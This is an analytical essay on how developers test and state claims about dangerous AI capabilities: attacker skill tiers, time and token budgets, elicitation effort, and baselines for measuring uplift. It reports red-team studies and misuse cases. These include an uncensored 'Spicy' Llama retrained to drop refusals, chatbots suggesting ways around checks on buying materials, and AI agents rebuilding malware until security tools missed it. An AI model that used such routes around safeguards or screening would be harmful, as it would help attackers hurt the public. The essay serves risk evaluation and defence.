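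The choice of actor also determines how much effort the developer must put into testing. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated actor, who will do little more than type questions. For a sophisticated actor, testers should use the best known methods, including extra training and software tools. Even those methods may not be enough for states, which may have private collections of software vulnerabilities on which to train a copy of the model. A developer that tests a model only as a novice would use it therefore has weak evidence about what more capable actors could do with it.

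### The easiest risk model

Developers cannot test every combination of actor, harm vector and target. Goemans and colleagues ask them to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a system that is incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely to be incapable of more difficult ones. Written out in full, the reasoning is roughly this:

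1. Risk models can be ranked by how much capability they demand from the AI system.
2. The developer has found the risk model that demands least and would still do unacceptable harm.
3. Tests show that the system cannot meet even that demand.
4. Every other risk model demands at least as much.
5. The system therefore cannot enable any of them.

The argument is strongest when the AI system acts alone, because human skill doesn't affect the comparison and it is fairly clear which tasks are harder. If an AI agent cannot break into a poorly defended website, it almost certainly can't break into a well-defended power station. The template calls for automated tests partly because someone with technical skill could build an agent more dangerous than a chatbot.

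The ranking still raises practical doubts. A system may be good at writing deceptive emails and poor at finding software flaws, so no single scale fits both, and developers have to test several harm vectors. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know which is easiest. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities.

When the system assists a person, "easiest" can refer to the attack or to the attacker, and the two readings lead to opposite choices. The system has to supply roughly what the attack requires minus what the attacker already knows, so for any given target, the least skilled attacker needs the most help. A developer that tests only novices because it considers them the easy case has therefore chosen the actors who are hardest to help. The system may fail to enable a data analyst to attack a power station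 and still give an experienced hacker the one thing they lacked.

The template partly avoids this problem by defining uplift as a move up one tier. Raising a non-expert to apprentice level takes less sophisticated help than raising an expert to the level of a state, so a system that can't do the former probably can't do the latter. But a system can make an expert more dangerous without raising them to the level of a state, and the template's definition doesn't count that gain. Premise 4 is true when the system raises someone a full tier, but it is unproven for help that falls short of that.

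The AI Security Institute also recommends the template only for systems with low enough capabilities, and warns that confidence in the conclusion should fall as test results approach the thresholds. OpenAI has already passed the point where the template would be much use for cyber attacks. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at its High threshold, and then announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. If a model might find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems by itself, showing that a data analyst gains little from it does not show that it is safe.

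### Uplift rises with skill and then falls

People with more skill should do at least as well with a model as people with less, since an expert can do anything a novice can. The chance p1 therefore never falls as skill rises, as long as motivation and budget stay the same. The same is true of p0. The *difference* between them can rise and then fall, as in these invented figures for a difficult laboratory task:

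| Person | Without the model (p0) | With the model (p1) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technical background | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
| Science undergraduate | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Doctoral student in a neighbouring field | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
| Specialist | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
| Team of specialists | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The person with no background gains little because they may not know what to ask, how to recognise a wrong answer or how to use good advice. The team gains little because it already succeeds. The doctoral student gains the most because they know enough to follow the advice but still have a lot to learn. A developer that tested only the people in the top row would find an uplift of one point and might report that the model adds almost nothing, missing the 35-point uplift two rows down.

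An absolute inability claim therefore carries over from experts to novices but not from novices to experts, and a no-uplift claim carries over in neither direction. If specialists with the model have at most a 1% chance of success, everyone less skilled also has at most a 1% chance. A low chance for novices doesn't set the same limit for experts. In the table, the person with no background has only a 1% chance with the model, but the specialist has a 92% chance.

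A developer making an absolute claim should test the most skilled actor that the claim covers. But many experts can already do the task without help, so a claim that covers them fails regardless of what the model can do. The developer then has to make a no-uplift claim instead and test each tier of actor separately.

Real projects with several steps can favour the expert even more strongly. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model raises the chance of getting one obscure step right from 5% to 50% but doesn't help with the other nine. An expert with a 95% chance at each of those nine goes from about 3% to 32% overall. A novice with a 30% chance at each goes from about one in a million to one in 100,000. The model multiplies both people's chances by ten, but the expert gains 28 percentage points and the novice gains practically nothing.

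An early OpenAI experiment gave some reason to suspect a pattern like this. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology students and 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Participants answered questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten.

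Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, the study could have missed a gain several times larger than the students' 0.25. The experts also used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so the larger gain among experts may come from the version rather than their skill. GPT-4 is several generations out of date, and its scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because OpenAI reported the groups separately, and a single average for all 100 people would have hidden the difference between them.

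Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 more strongly because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices. It later wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people had abused its models, that tests had clearly shown Opus 4 to be well below the level at which it could meaningfully assist a *sophisticated* user in dangerous biological research. Anthropic added that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

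### Who has actually sought such help

Trials recruit people to play attackers, while Anthropic's September 2026 report draws on what its customers asked Claude. The report describes five biology cases in which people used Claude for work that could support weapons development. All of them were working scientists, not novices, and Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm.

One case began with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The request came through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third case, a customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application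 about the virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The remaining two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly for what they said were medical purposes.

The amount of help varied. Anthropic's filters kept the bird flu researcher on its weakest models, and the company judged that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. The filters interfered little with the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed them on the assumption that the threat actor would be a novice trying to make *known* weapons, so they were not meant to catch specialists' research on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that it could offer its strongest biological capabilities safely only through programmes for users it has checked.

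This is good evidence that scientists want help from frontier models badly enough to evade restrictions, but poor evidence that weapon makers do. In *Anthropic report* (2026), Céline Gounder reports that the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz thinks it is impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence about the country concerned. Hidden accounts might be a sign of secrecy, but an ordinary scientist might equally use them to get the best available tool. Another expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks.

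Anthropic chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, which also affects who appears in them. A separate 30-day search of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", where one would expect scientists, found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian work. The absence of novices from the report doesn't show that novices aren't trying, because a novice who openly asks for a weapon would probably be refused and never become a case study.

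The cyber section of the report describes a wider range of actors. A hacktivist with stolen access keys, several criminals working for money and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier, and that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. For these lone operators, at least, the answer to the template's question about moving up a tier seems to be yes.

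The espionage operator also gained. Anthropic linked this operator to Russian state espionage and counted more than 20 organisations among its targets. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, and rebuilt the software until they no longer did. Such an actor could have broken into many of these targets without AI, so its uplift might look small if measured only by whether attacks succeed. Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, and by those measures the gain was large. The most skilled actors show low uplift in the laboratory table partly because of the endpoint used. Goemans and colleagues had already identified this as unfinished work, because their definition of uplift counts gains in skill but not larger or more frequent attacks.

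### States and nuclear weapons

A state that wants a nuclear weapon is an extreme case of an actor whose main obstacle isn't a lack of knowledge. OpenAI notes that such a state would need fissile material and specialised equipment as well as classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. One might conclude that a chatbot wouldn't help the state.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025) argue that AI could make it less certain that others would detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in time. They describe a race between technologies that help a state build a weapon and technologies that help others detect the attempt. AI can speed up weapon-building by substituting for scarce expert knowledge. Their "Relative Advantage Index" measures the balance between the two kinds of technology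 over time. In their simulations, AI drives weapon-building technologies along an S-shaped growth curve, while detection improves in occasional steps, so weapon-building can pull ahead between those steps.

The endpoint here is a weapon that nobody discovers until it is too late to stop. A state might have a high chance of eventually building a bomb but a low chance of doing so undetected, and a model could raise the second chance without changing the first. OpenAI includes the same condition in a category it is still researching, which concerns models that speed up nuclear development "while remaining undetected".

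Allison and Herzog present a theoretical model whose results depend on assumed growth rates. They don't measure any state's use of AI systems. If AI also improved detection quickly, the builders' advantage could shrink or disappear. Their work shows how an inability claim about states could be wrong, but it doesn't establish that current models help states in this way.

There is some direct evidence for conventional weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had hardware and some expertise. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. A wealthy state would have hired the engineers. A poorer programme may be nearer the middle of the skill table, with enough knowledge to use the help but too few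 staff to do without it. This is presumably why Anthropic wrote its 2025 threshold for *moderately* resourced states.

### Many novices or a few experts

A developer that knows the uplift for each tier still has to decide which tier matters most. The added risk from a tier is roughly the number of people in it who attempt an attack, times the uplift for each, times the harm from a successful attack. For example, in a hypothetical year, 2,000 novices and five experts attempt an attack, and the model raises each novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and each expert's by ten percentage points.

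| Actor | Attempts | Uplift per attempt | Added expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2,000 | 0.01 points | 0.2 |
| Experts | 5 | 10 points | 0.5 |

The five experts account for most of the added risk. If 10,000 novices made an attempt instead, they would add one expected success, which is more than the experts add. At these levels of uplift, novices add more risk than experts if they outnumber them by more than a thousand to one. If an expert's successful attack did ten times as much harm as a novice's, the novices would need to outnumber the experts by more than ten thousand to one.

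Trials cannot settle this comparison. If 77 novices all failed the task with the model, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8% at 95% confidence. Across 2,000 attempts that would mean 76 successes, far more than the 0.2 in the table. For experts the uplift is large enough to measure in principle, but a trial would need about 290 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 20% to 30%. That is more than ten times as many as in OpenAI's 2024 trial.

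Google made estimates of this general kind in its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro. It drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgment to estimate how much harm might follow if a model helped a given actor. Google calls the estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and uses them to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. The number of attempts is probably the least reliable figure in any such calculation, because very few people have tried to carry out a biological attack and no test of a model can measure how many more would try if they thought they could succeed.

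## The budget: time, money, equipment and computing power

The uplift figures for novices and experts all assumed a fixed budget. Changing the budget changes both p0 and p1, often by different amounts, so the same person may gain a lot from a model over six months and almost nothing over a weekend.

### The parts of a budget

Calendar time is how long the attacker has until the deadline, while working hours are the time the attacker spends on the project. Five hundred working hours take about three months full-time, or nearly two years at five hours a week. A model that answers questions well saves working hours, but it can't do much to shorten a six-week delivery. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed its attacker up to a year and didn't specify working hours, while the 2025 laboratory trial allowed its novices 39 sessions, so the two budgets are hard to compare.

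Money buys equipment, materials and other people's help, but a dollar figure can't express the whole budget because some things are not for sale to everyone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares an actor's resources to a ladder. Each actor starts with some rungs, such as expertise, money, materials, staff or access, and AI can add some of the missing ones. For example, a model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply the centrifuges, so the explanation is of little use to a person without centrifuges and possibly of much more use to a state that has them.

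Helpers add working hours and skills, though each extra person who knows about the plan is also someone who might report it.

The budget also includes the attacker's skill at drawing out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation, and the computing power the model uses in its own attempts. These mattered little when a chatbot answered one question at a time, but they matter a great deal now that models can work alone for hours.

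### One project with different deadlines

Suppose an attacker needs ten months on average to complete a project without a model and five months with one. Suppose also that somebody who hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the following month. The chance of success by month T is then:

1 − e^(−T/mean)

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and the mean is ten months without the model and five with it.

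| Deadline | Without the model (p0) | With the model (p1) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (T = 0.5) | 4.9% | 9.5% | 4.6 points | 1.95 |
| Six months | 45% | 70% | 25 points | 1.55 |
| One year | 70% | 91% | 21 points | 1.30 |
| Three years | 97% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 1.03 |

The model halves the average time in every row. A developer that tolerates an uplift of five percentage points could still claim no uplift with a time budget of two weeks or three years, but not with one of six months or a year.

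To derive this pattern, let x = e^(−T/10) be the chance that an attacker without the model has not succeeded by the deadline. With the model, that chance is x². The difference between the success rates is x − x², which peaks at 25 points when x is one half, just before month seven. The ratio is 1 + x, which falls steadily from about 2 to 1. If the developer instead tolerates a ratio of up to 1.5, the no-uplift claim fails at every deadline before that peak and holds from the peak onward, so it first holds when the model adds most to the attacker's chance of success.

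An absolute inability claim with a tolerance of 1% does much worse, because the attacker with the model exceeds that tolerance after about a day and a half.

Assuming a constant monthly chance of success fits an attacker who keeps making fresh attempts, but many projects have stages that nobody can skip. Suppose the averages stay at ten and five months, but the first three months are unavoidable waiting. At two weeks, both chances of success are zero, and no trial of that length could detect any uplift. At six months they are about 35% and 78%, a larger gap than before. The choice of deadline can therefore matter even more for projects with a minimum duration.

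A developer could avoid choosing a deadline by reporting how much time the model saves, which in this example is always five months on average. But a short trial can't measure that directly. If the researchers stop after two weeks, more than 90% of the participants in each group will not have finished. The average depends on when those people would have finished, so the researchers would have to assume the shape of the rest of the curve.

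Real attackers seldom have a formal deadline, but they may run out of money, lose interest or get caught. The deadline in a claim should reflect how long the named actor could plausibly keep going, which is much longer for a state programme than for an angry individual.

### Token limits

When a model works alone, testers usually set its budget in tokens instead of months. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. In the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the limit covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. An AI agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so it uses up a million tokens quickly.

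Token limits once mattered little in testing, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens rarely helped. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, reports that this changed with models released from November 2025 onwards. These models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or steps. Both let the models condense their earlier work to fit their limited working memory. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

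AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is an increase of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the same trend held at smaller budgets, the success rate would be close to zero at one million tokens, and a developer that tested the model with that limit could accurately report that it failed nearly every task.

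*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such curves flatten out. Ten models attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag exercises five times, again with a limit of 50 million tokens. The researchers compared each model's score at the limit with its score at half the limit. They called the remaining growth weak if it was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the models had weak growth, so all ten would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

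The same paper covers The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it. Three of the five models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The much newer Claude Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score.

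Token limits affect long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so none would have completed it under a limit of 10 million.

AISI also estimates models' "time horizons", the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. For the best models AISI had tested, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The limit also affects how fast models seem to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the preceding year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

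### What a failure at a small limit shows

If a model fails a task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the test shows that it could not finish within that limit using the software provided. This supports the claim that the model can't do the task for an attacker limited to that many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues similarly write that results at low limits are informative about misuse by poorly resourced actors, and results at high limits about what well-resourced actors could achieve.

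AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but hardly any attacker has so little to spend. Even the lowest level on RAND's scale of attackers has up to $1,000. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An amateur with $1,000 could therefore pay for 11 such attempts, or more than a billion tokens, and few published tests use close to that many.

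A low token limit is legitimate for comparing models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, and acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the limit alone had caused its earlier failures on that task.

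AISI includes the token limit when it states a result in full. It says that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. A developer that left out the token limit would be making a much broader claim.

A score that stays flat as the budget grows is better evidence of inability than a single low score. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to ten million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cyber security by calculating what completed runs would have scored if they had stopped at a lower budget. Success on offensive exercises rose with spending, but on a defensive exercise, in which agents searched records of an attack, the runs that spent more did not necessarily score higher. The extra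 money often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the important clue.

But a curve can also flatten because of how the test works. A model with no way to condense its earlier work may fill its context window, and a time limit may stop it before it reaches the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues therefore attribute a flat curve to the model and their test procedure together.

A model may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack focused on industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this doesn't necessarily show that the model is weak at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. By May AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower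 in three of ten attempts.

Cost is a weak excuse for testing only at low limits. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, at $10 an attempt, cost about $3,550 per model. Tests that run to billions of tokens would cost far more, and AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

### Effort spent on drawing out the model's abilities

Two people with the same model and the same number of tokens can get different results. One may accept the model's first answer, while the other gives it tools, has it check its work and has it start again when it goes wrong. A developer's test results therefore depend partly on how hard its testers tried.

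McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound. Even so, letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on the five benchmarks where they measured it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, repeated answers added about 9 points without feedback and 25 when the model was told whether each answer was right.

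The same computing budget may help a cyber attacker much more than a biological one. A hacker or the hacker's AI agent usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but someone with a written plan for a biological weapon can't find out whether it works without doing laboratory work.

Results also depend on how the user divides the tokens. With the same total budget, splitting one long attempt into ten shorter independent ones raised the chance of at least one correct answer on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, splitting made almost no difference on average, and three of the newest models did worse. This measure counts any correct answer among the ten, so it applies to attackers who can tell which attempt worked.

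To choose between long and short attempts, Irregular uses "cost per success", the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If cost is proportional to tokens and a 50-million-token attempt costs $10, a two-million-token attempt costs 40 cents. At the success rates in AISI's illustrative model, 5% for short attempts and 30% for long ones, each success would cost $8 with short attempts and about $33 with long ones. An attacker who can retry freely would therefore do better with many short attempts, except on tasks that short attempts never solve. For those tasks, the cost per success of short attempts is infinite, even if the average across all tasks looks low. Outside a test, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders, which makes retrying less attractive.

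One skilled person can build good methods into software that people who could never have written it can then use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have begun using AI hacking frameworks that security professionals built to test defences. They combine these with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that this makes attacks faster, larger, more persistent and cheaper, although the weaknesses they exploit are not new. An attacker can therefore go after more targets with the same money and time.

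### When money replaces skill

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and had not planted a route in for attackers to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

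Constantin (2026) gives the costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, which would still be very high.

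In the 2024 cyber template, the non-technical novice has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The money would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, which would take less time than that. The template's practitioner has the same $1,000. If the model does all the technical work, the two have nearly the same chance of success with it, and the novice gains far more because the novice started much lower. In the earlier pattern, people with no background gained little because they couldn't make use of good advice. That pattern is partly reversed when an agent carries out the work, because the user no longer has to understand the advice.

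An attacker still needs some skill. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a real attacker would have to get round them or find an equally capable unrestricted model. The attacker also has to set up the software, choose a target, avoid arrest and turn network access into money or damage. In some tests the attacker starts with an advantage. In The Last Ones, for example, AISI says the attacker already has initial access to the network. Attackers can buy some of what they need, including stolen access, but they have to know where to buy it and whom to trust.

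How much help a given sum buys also depends on the model. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could make one attempt with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved reliably, Opus cost about $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents. The cheaper model saves nothing on tasks that only the stronger one can solve. A claim that states the attacker's budget in tokens therefore leaves out the price, while a budget in dollars needs updating as prices fall.

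Money is a weaker substitute for skill in biological and nuclear weapons work than in cyber operations. CSIS points out that cyber operations can take place entirely online, whereas harmful work in the life sciences still requires materials and physical experiments. An agent that can run an entire network attack can at most plan and advise on the physical parts of a weapons project, unless somebody connects it to equipment.

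### The cost clause in Anthropic's AI research threshold

Claims that a model lacks a capability can also depend on money when they aren't about misuse. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI systems that automate research in important fields, though for now the company tests only for automation of AI research. It worries that this automation could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats would arrive very quickly.

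A model can meet this threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Suppose these people cost the company $1 billion a year. A model that could do all their work for $4 billion a year would meet the threshold, but an equally capable model that cost $6 billion would not. If the price of computing then halved, the second model would cost $3 billion and meet the threshold without any change in its abilities.

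Such a clause makes sense because if replacing one researcher costs as much as employing a hundred, the company is unlikely to do it on a large scale, and the feared acceleration may not happen. But the factor of five is a judgment, and the threshold doesn't specify whether "costs" means what Anthropic pays to run a model or what a customer would pay. The company also might not be able to hire another thousand excellent researchers at any salary, in which case paying ten times as much for AI to do the work could be worthwhile.

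Anthropic's alternative test covers some of these cases. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the new rate both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. A very expensive model that doubled the pace of progress would therefore cross the threshold despite failing the cost test.

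A claim that a model is below this threshold therefore requires evidence about prices and the pace of research as well as about the model's abilities.

### Unlimited budgets

One could object that inability claims are worthless, because an attacker with unlimited money and time could hire experts, build laboratories and run a model for years. Any claim that such an attacker would fail would then be false.

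This is nearly right for claims of absolute inability. In the deadline example, the attacker's chance of success with the model approaches 100% as the deadline is extended, so it eventually exceeds any tolerance below 100%. But the chance without the model also approaches 100%, so the difference the model makes shrinks towards zero. An unlimited budget therefore makes absolute claims false and tends to make no-uplift claims true. A developer learns little from either result about real attackers, who have limited money and time, so it is sensible to state a budget that the named actor could plausibly have.

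Rising costs offer a developer little protection when they start low, even though each extra gain in success requires twice as many tokens as the one before. On the line drawn from AISI's illustration, going from a 30% success rate to 60% takes about 5.6 further doublings, or nearly 48 times as many tokens. If the attempt at 30% costs $10, the attempt at 60% costs about $480. The line may well bend before then, and AISI has not shown that it continues that far.

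Extra spending does not seem to help with some tasks, at least for a given model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the hardest category. More attempts with the same model might not have changed that, but a newer model might, and for less money. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra usually completed it for less than $200.

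## The baseline: what the actor could use instead

Without a model, a person with a year and some money could still read, search the internet, buy software or ask somebody. The chance of success without the model, p0, depends on which of these the claim takes as its baseline.

### Five possible baselines

Researchers can choose from at least five baselines, each suited to a different question. The figures below are invented and describe one science graduate who spends a year on a difficult laboratory task.

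| Baseline | Question it answers | Without the model (p0) | With the model (p1) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help at all | How much useful knowledge does the model have? | 1% | 22% | 21 points |
| Textbooks and internet search without AI | What does AI add to published information? | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Internet search and older AI models | What does this model add to the AI that people already have? | 24% | 31% | 7 points |
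| Internet search and specialist software | What does the model add to professional tools? | 10% | 38% | 28 points |
| Internet search and a hired expert | Could the actor pay a person for the same help? | 45% | 48% | 3 points |

A developer that tolerates an uplift of ten points could claim no uplift only if the graduate already has older AI models or a hired expert.

Adding a tool to the baseline usually reduces the uplift, because the tool does some of the model's job. Specialist software increases the uplift here, because the graduate can't operate it alone but the model can explain how to use it. Adding the software therefore leaves p0 at 10% and raises p1 from 30% to 38%.

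An absolute inability claim doesn't subtract p0, but it still needs a stated baseline because the actor uses the model together with everything else available to them. In the table, p1 ranges from 22% to 48% for the same person and model, depending on the baseline.

### Two exercises without a control group

In two 2023 studies, both co-written by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, people used chatbots to plan how to obtain a pandemic virus. Neither study had a comparison group that used only the internet.

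*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT class. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour with GPT-4 and several other chatbots. The chatbots named four viruses, pointed the groups to published laboratory methods and suggested ways around some of the checks on buying materials. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

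The participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to tell how much of what they learned depended on the chatbots. A search-only group might have found anywhere from none to all four of the viruses in the hour. Gupta and colleagues list the exercise as having no controlled estimate of uplift. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise and acknowledge that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

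A few months later, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described a hackathon in which 17 participants, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, and searched the web for materials that the chatbots could not supply. One version was the ordinary chat model, and the other, which the researchers called "Spicy", was a copy that developers had trained not to refuse, at a cost of about $200.

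The researchers scored the conversations against a checklist of the information needed. No participant obtained all of it, though one came very close. The ordinary version refused most of the malicious questions, and all but one participant found the Spicy version much more helpful.

This comparison has a control, but only for the effect of removing the refusals. It is good evidence that refusals offer little protection once anyone can download and retrain a model. It can't measure uplift over the internet, because every participant had a chatbot. The researchers also drew their checklist from online resources and scientific papers, so an expert could have found everything on it without AI, but nobody measured how much of it a non-expert could find.

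The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn criticized both papers in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay about the evidence behind proposals to restrict open models. The essay proposes two tests for such evidence. Under the "principle of substitution", researchers should show that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. Under the "blocker principle", they should show that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in something else, such as obtaining materials, a model that supplies all the missing knowledge removes only 0.1% of the difficulty.

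Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, writing that they did not claim models provide otherwise unattainable information. They claimed that models help people understand complex subjects quickly and judge whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior".

1a3orn answered by imagining a world in which nobody invented Google's search method until 2020. Researchers there could write the same defence with "Google search" in place of "LLMs" and "print journal articles" in place of the internet. Few people would accept it as a reason to ban search engines.

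The defence does identify a real kind of uplift, since help that saves time or encourages more people to try can increase risk even if every fact is public. But showing that a model saves time requires a comparison, which Gopal and colleagues could have made by giving a second group a search engine and the same three hours.

The same problem affects expert testing without a time-matched control. Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information from its models, and that the models could probably help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. 1a3orn asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet, and whether the comparison allowed for textbooks and journal subscriptions. Anthropic had not published enough for readers to tell.

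In the discussion below *Propaganda or Science*, one of the hackathon study's authors agreed that some of the criticisms were justified. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of the authors worked, wanted to see a version of the study with a no-AI control group. The employee also pointed out that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share. That is a good reason to withhold transcripts, but it doesn't explain why the study had no control group, since researchers can publish each group's average score without publishing any answers.

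### RAND's red-team study

In the summer of 2023, RAND had 12 main teams of three people play attackers planning a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot called "LLM A", and one had the internet and "LLM B". RAND did not identify the models.

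The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours, so a team had at most 240 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. The threat actor was therefore a small group with some relevant knowledge rather than a lone novice.

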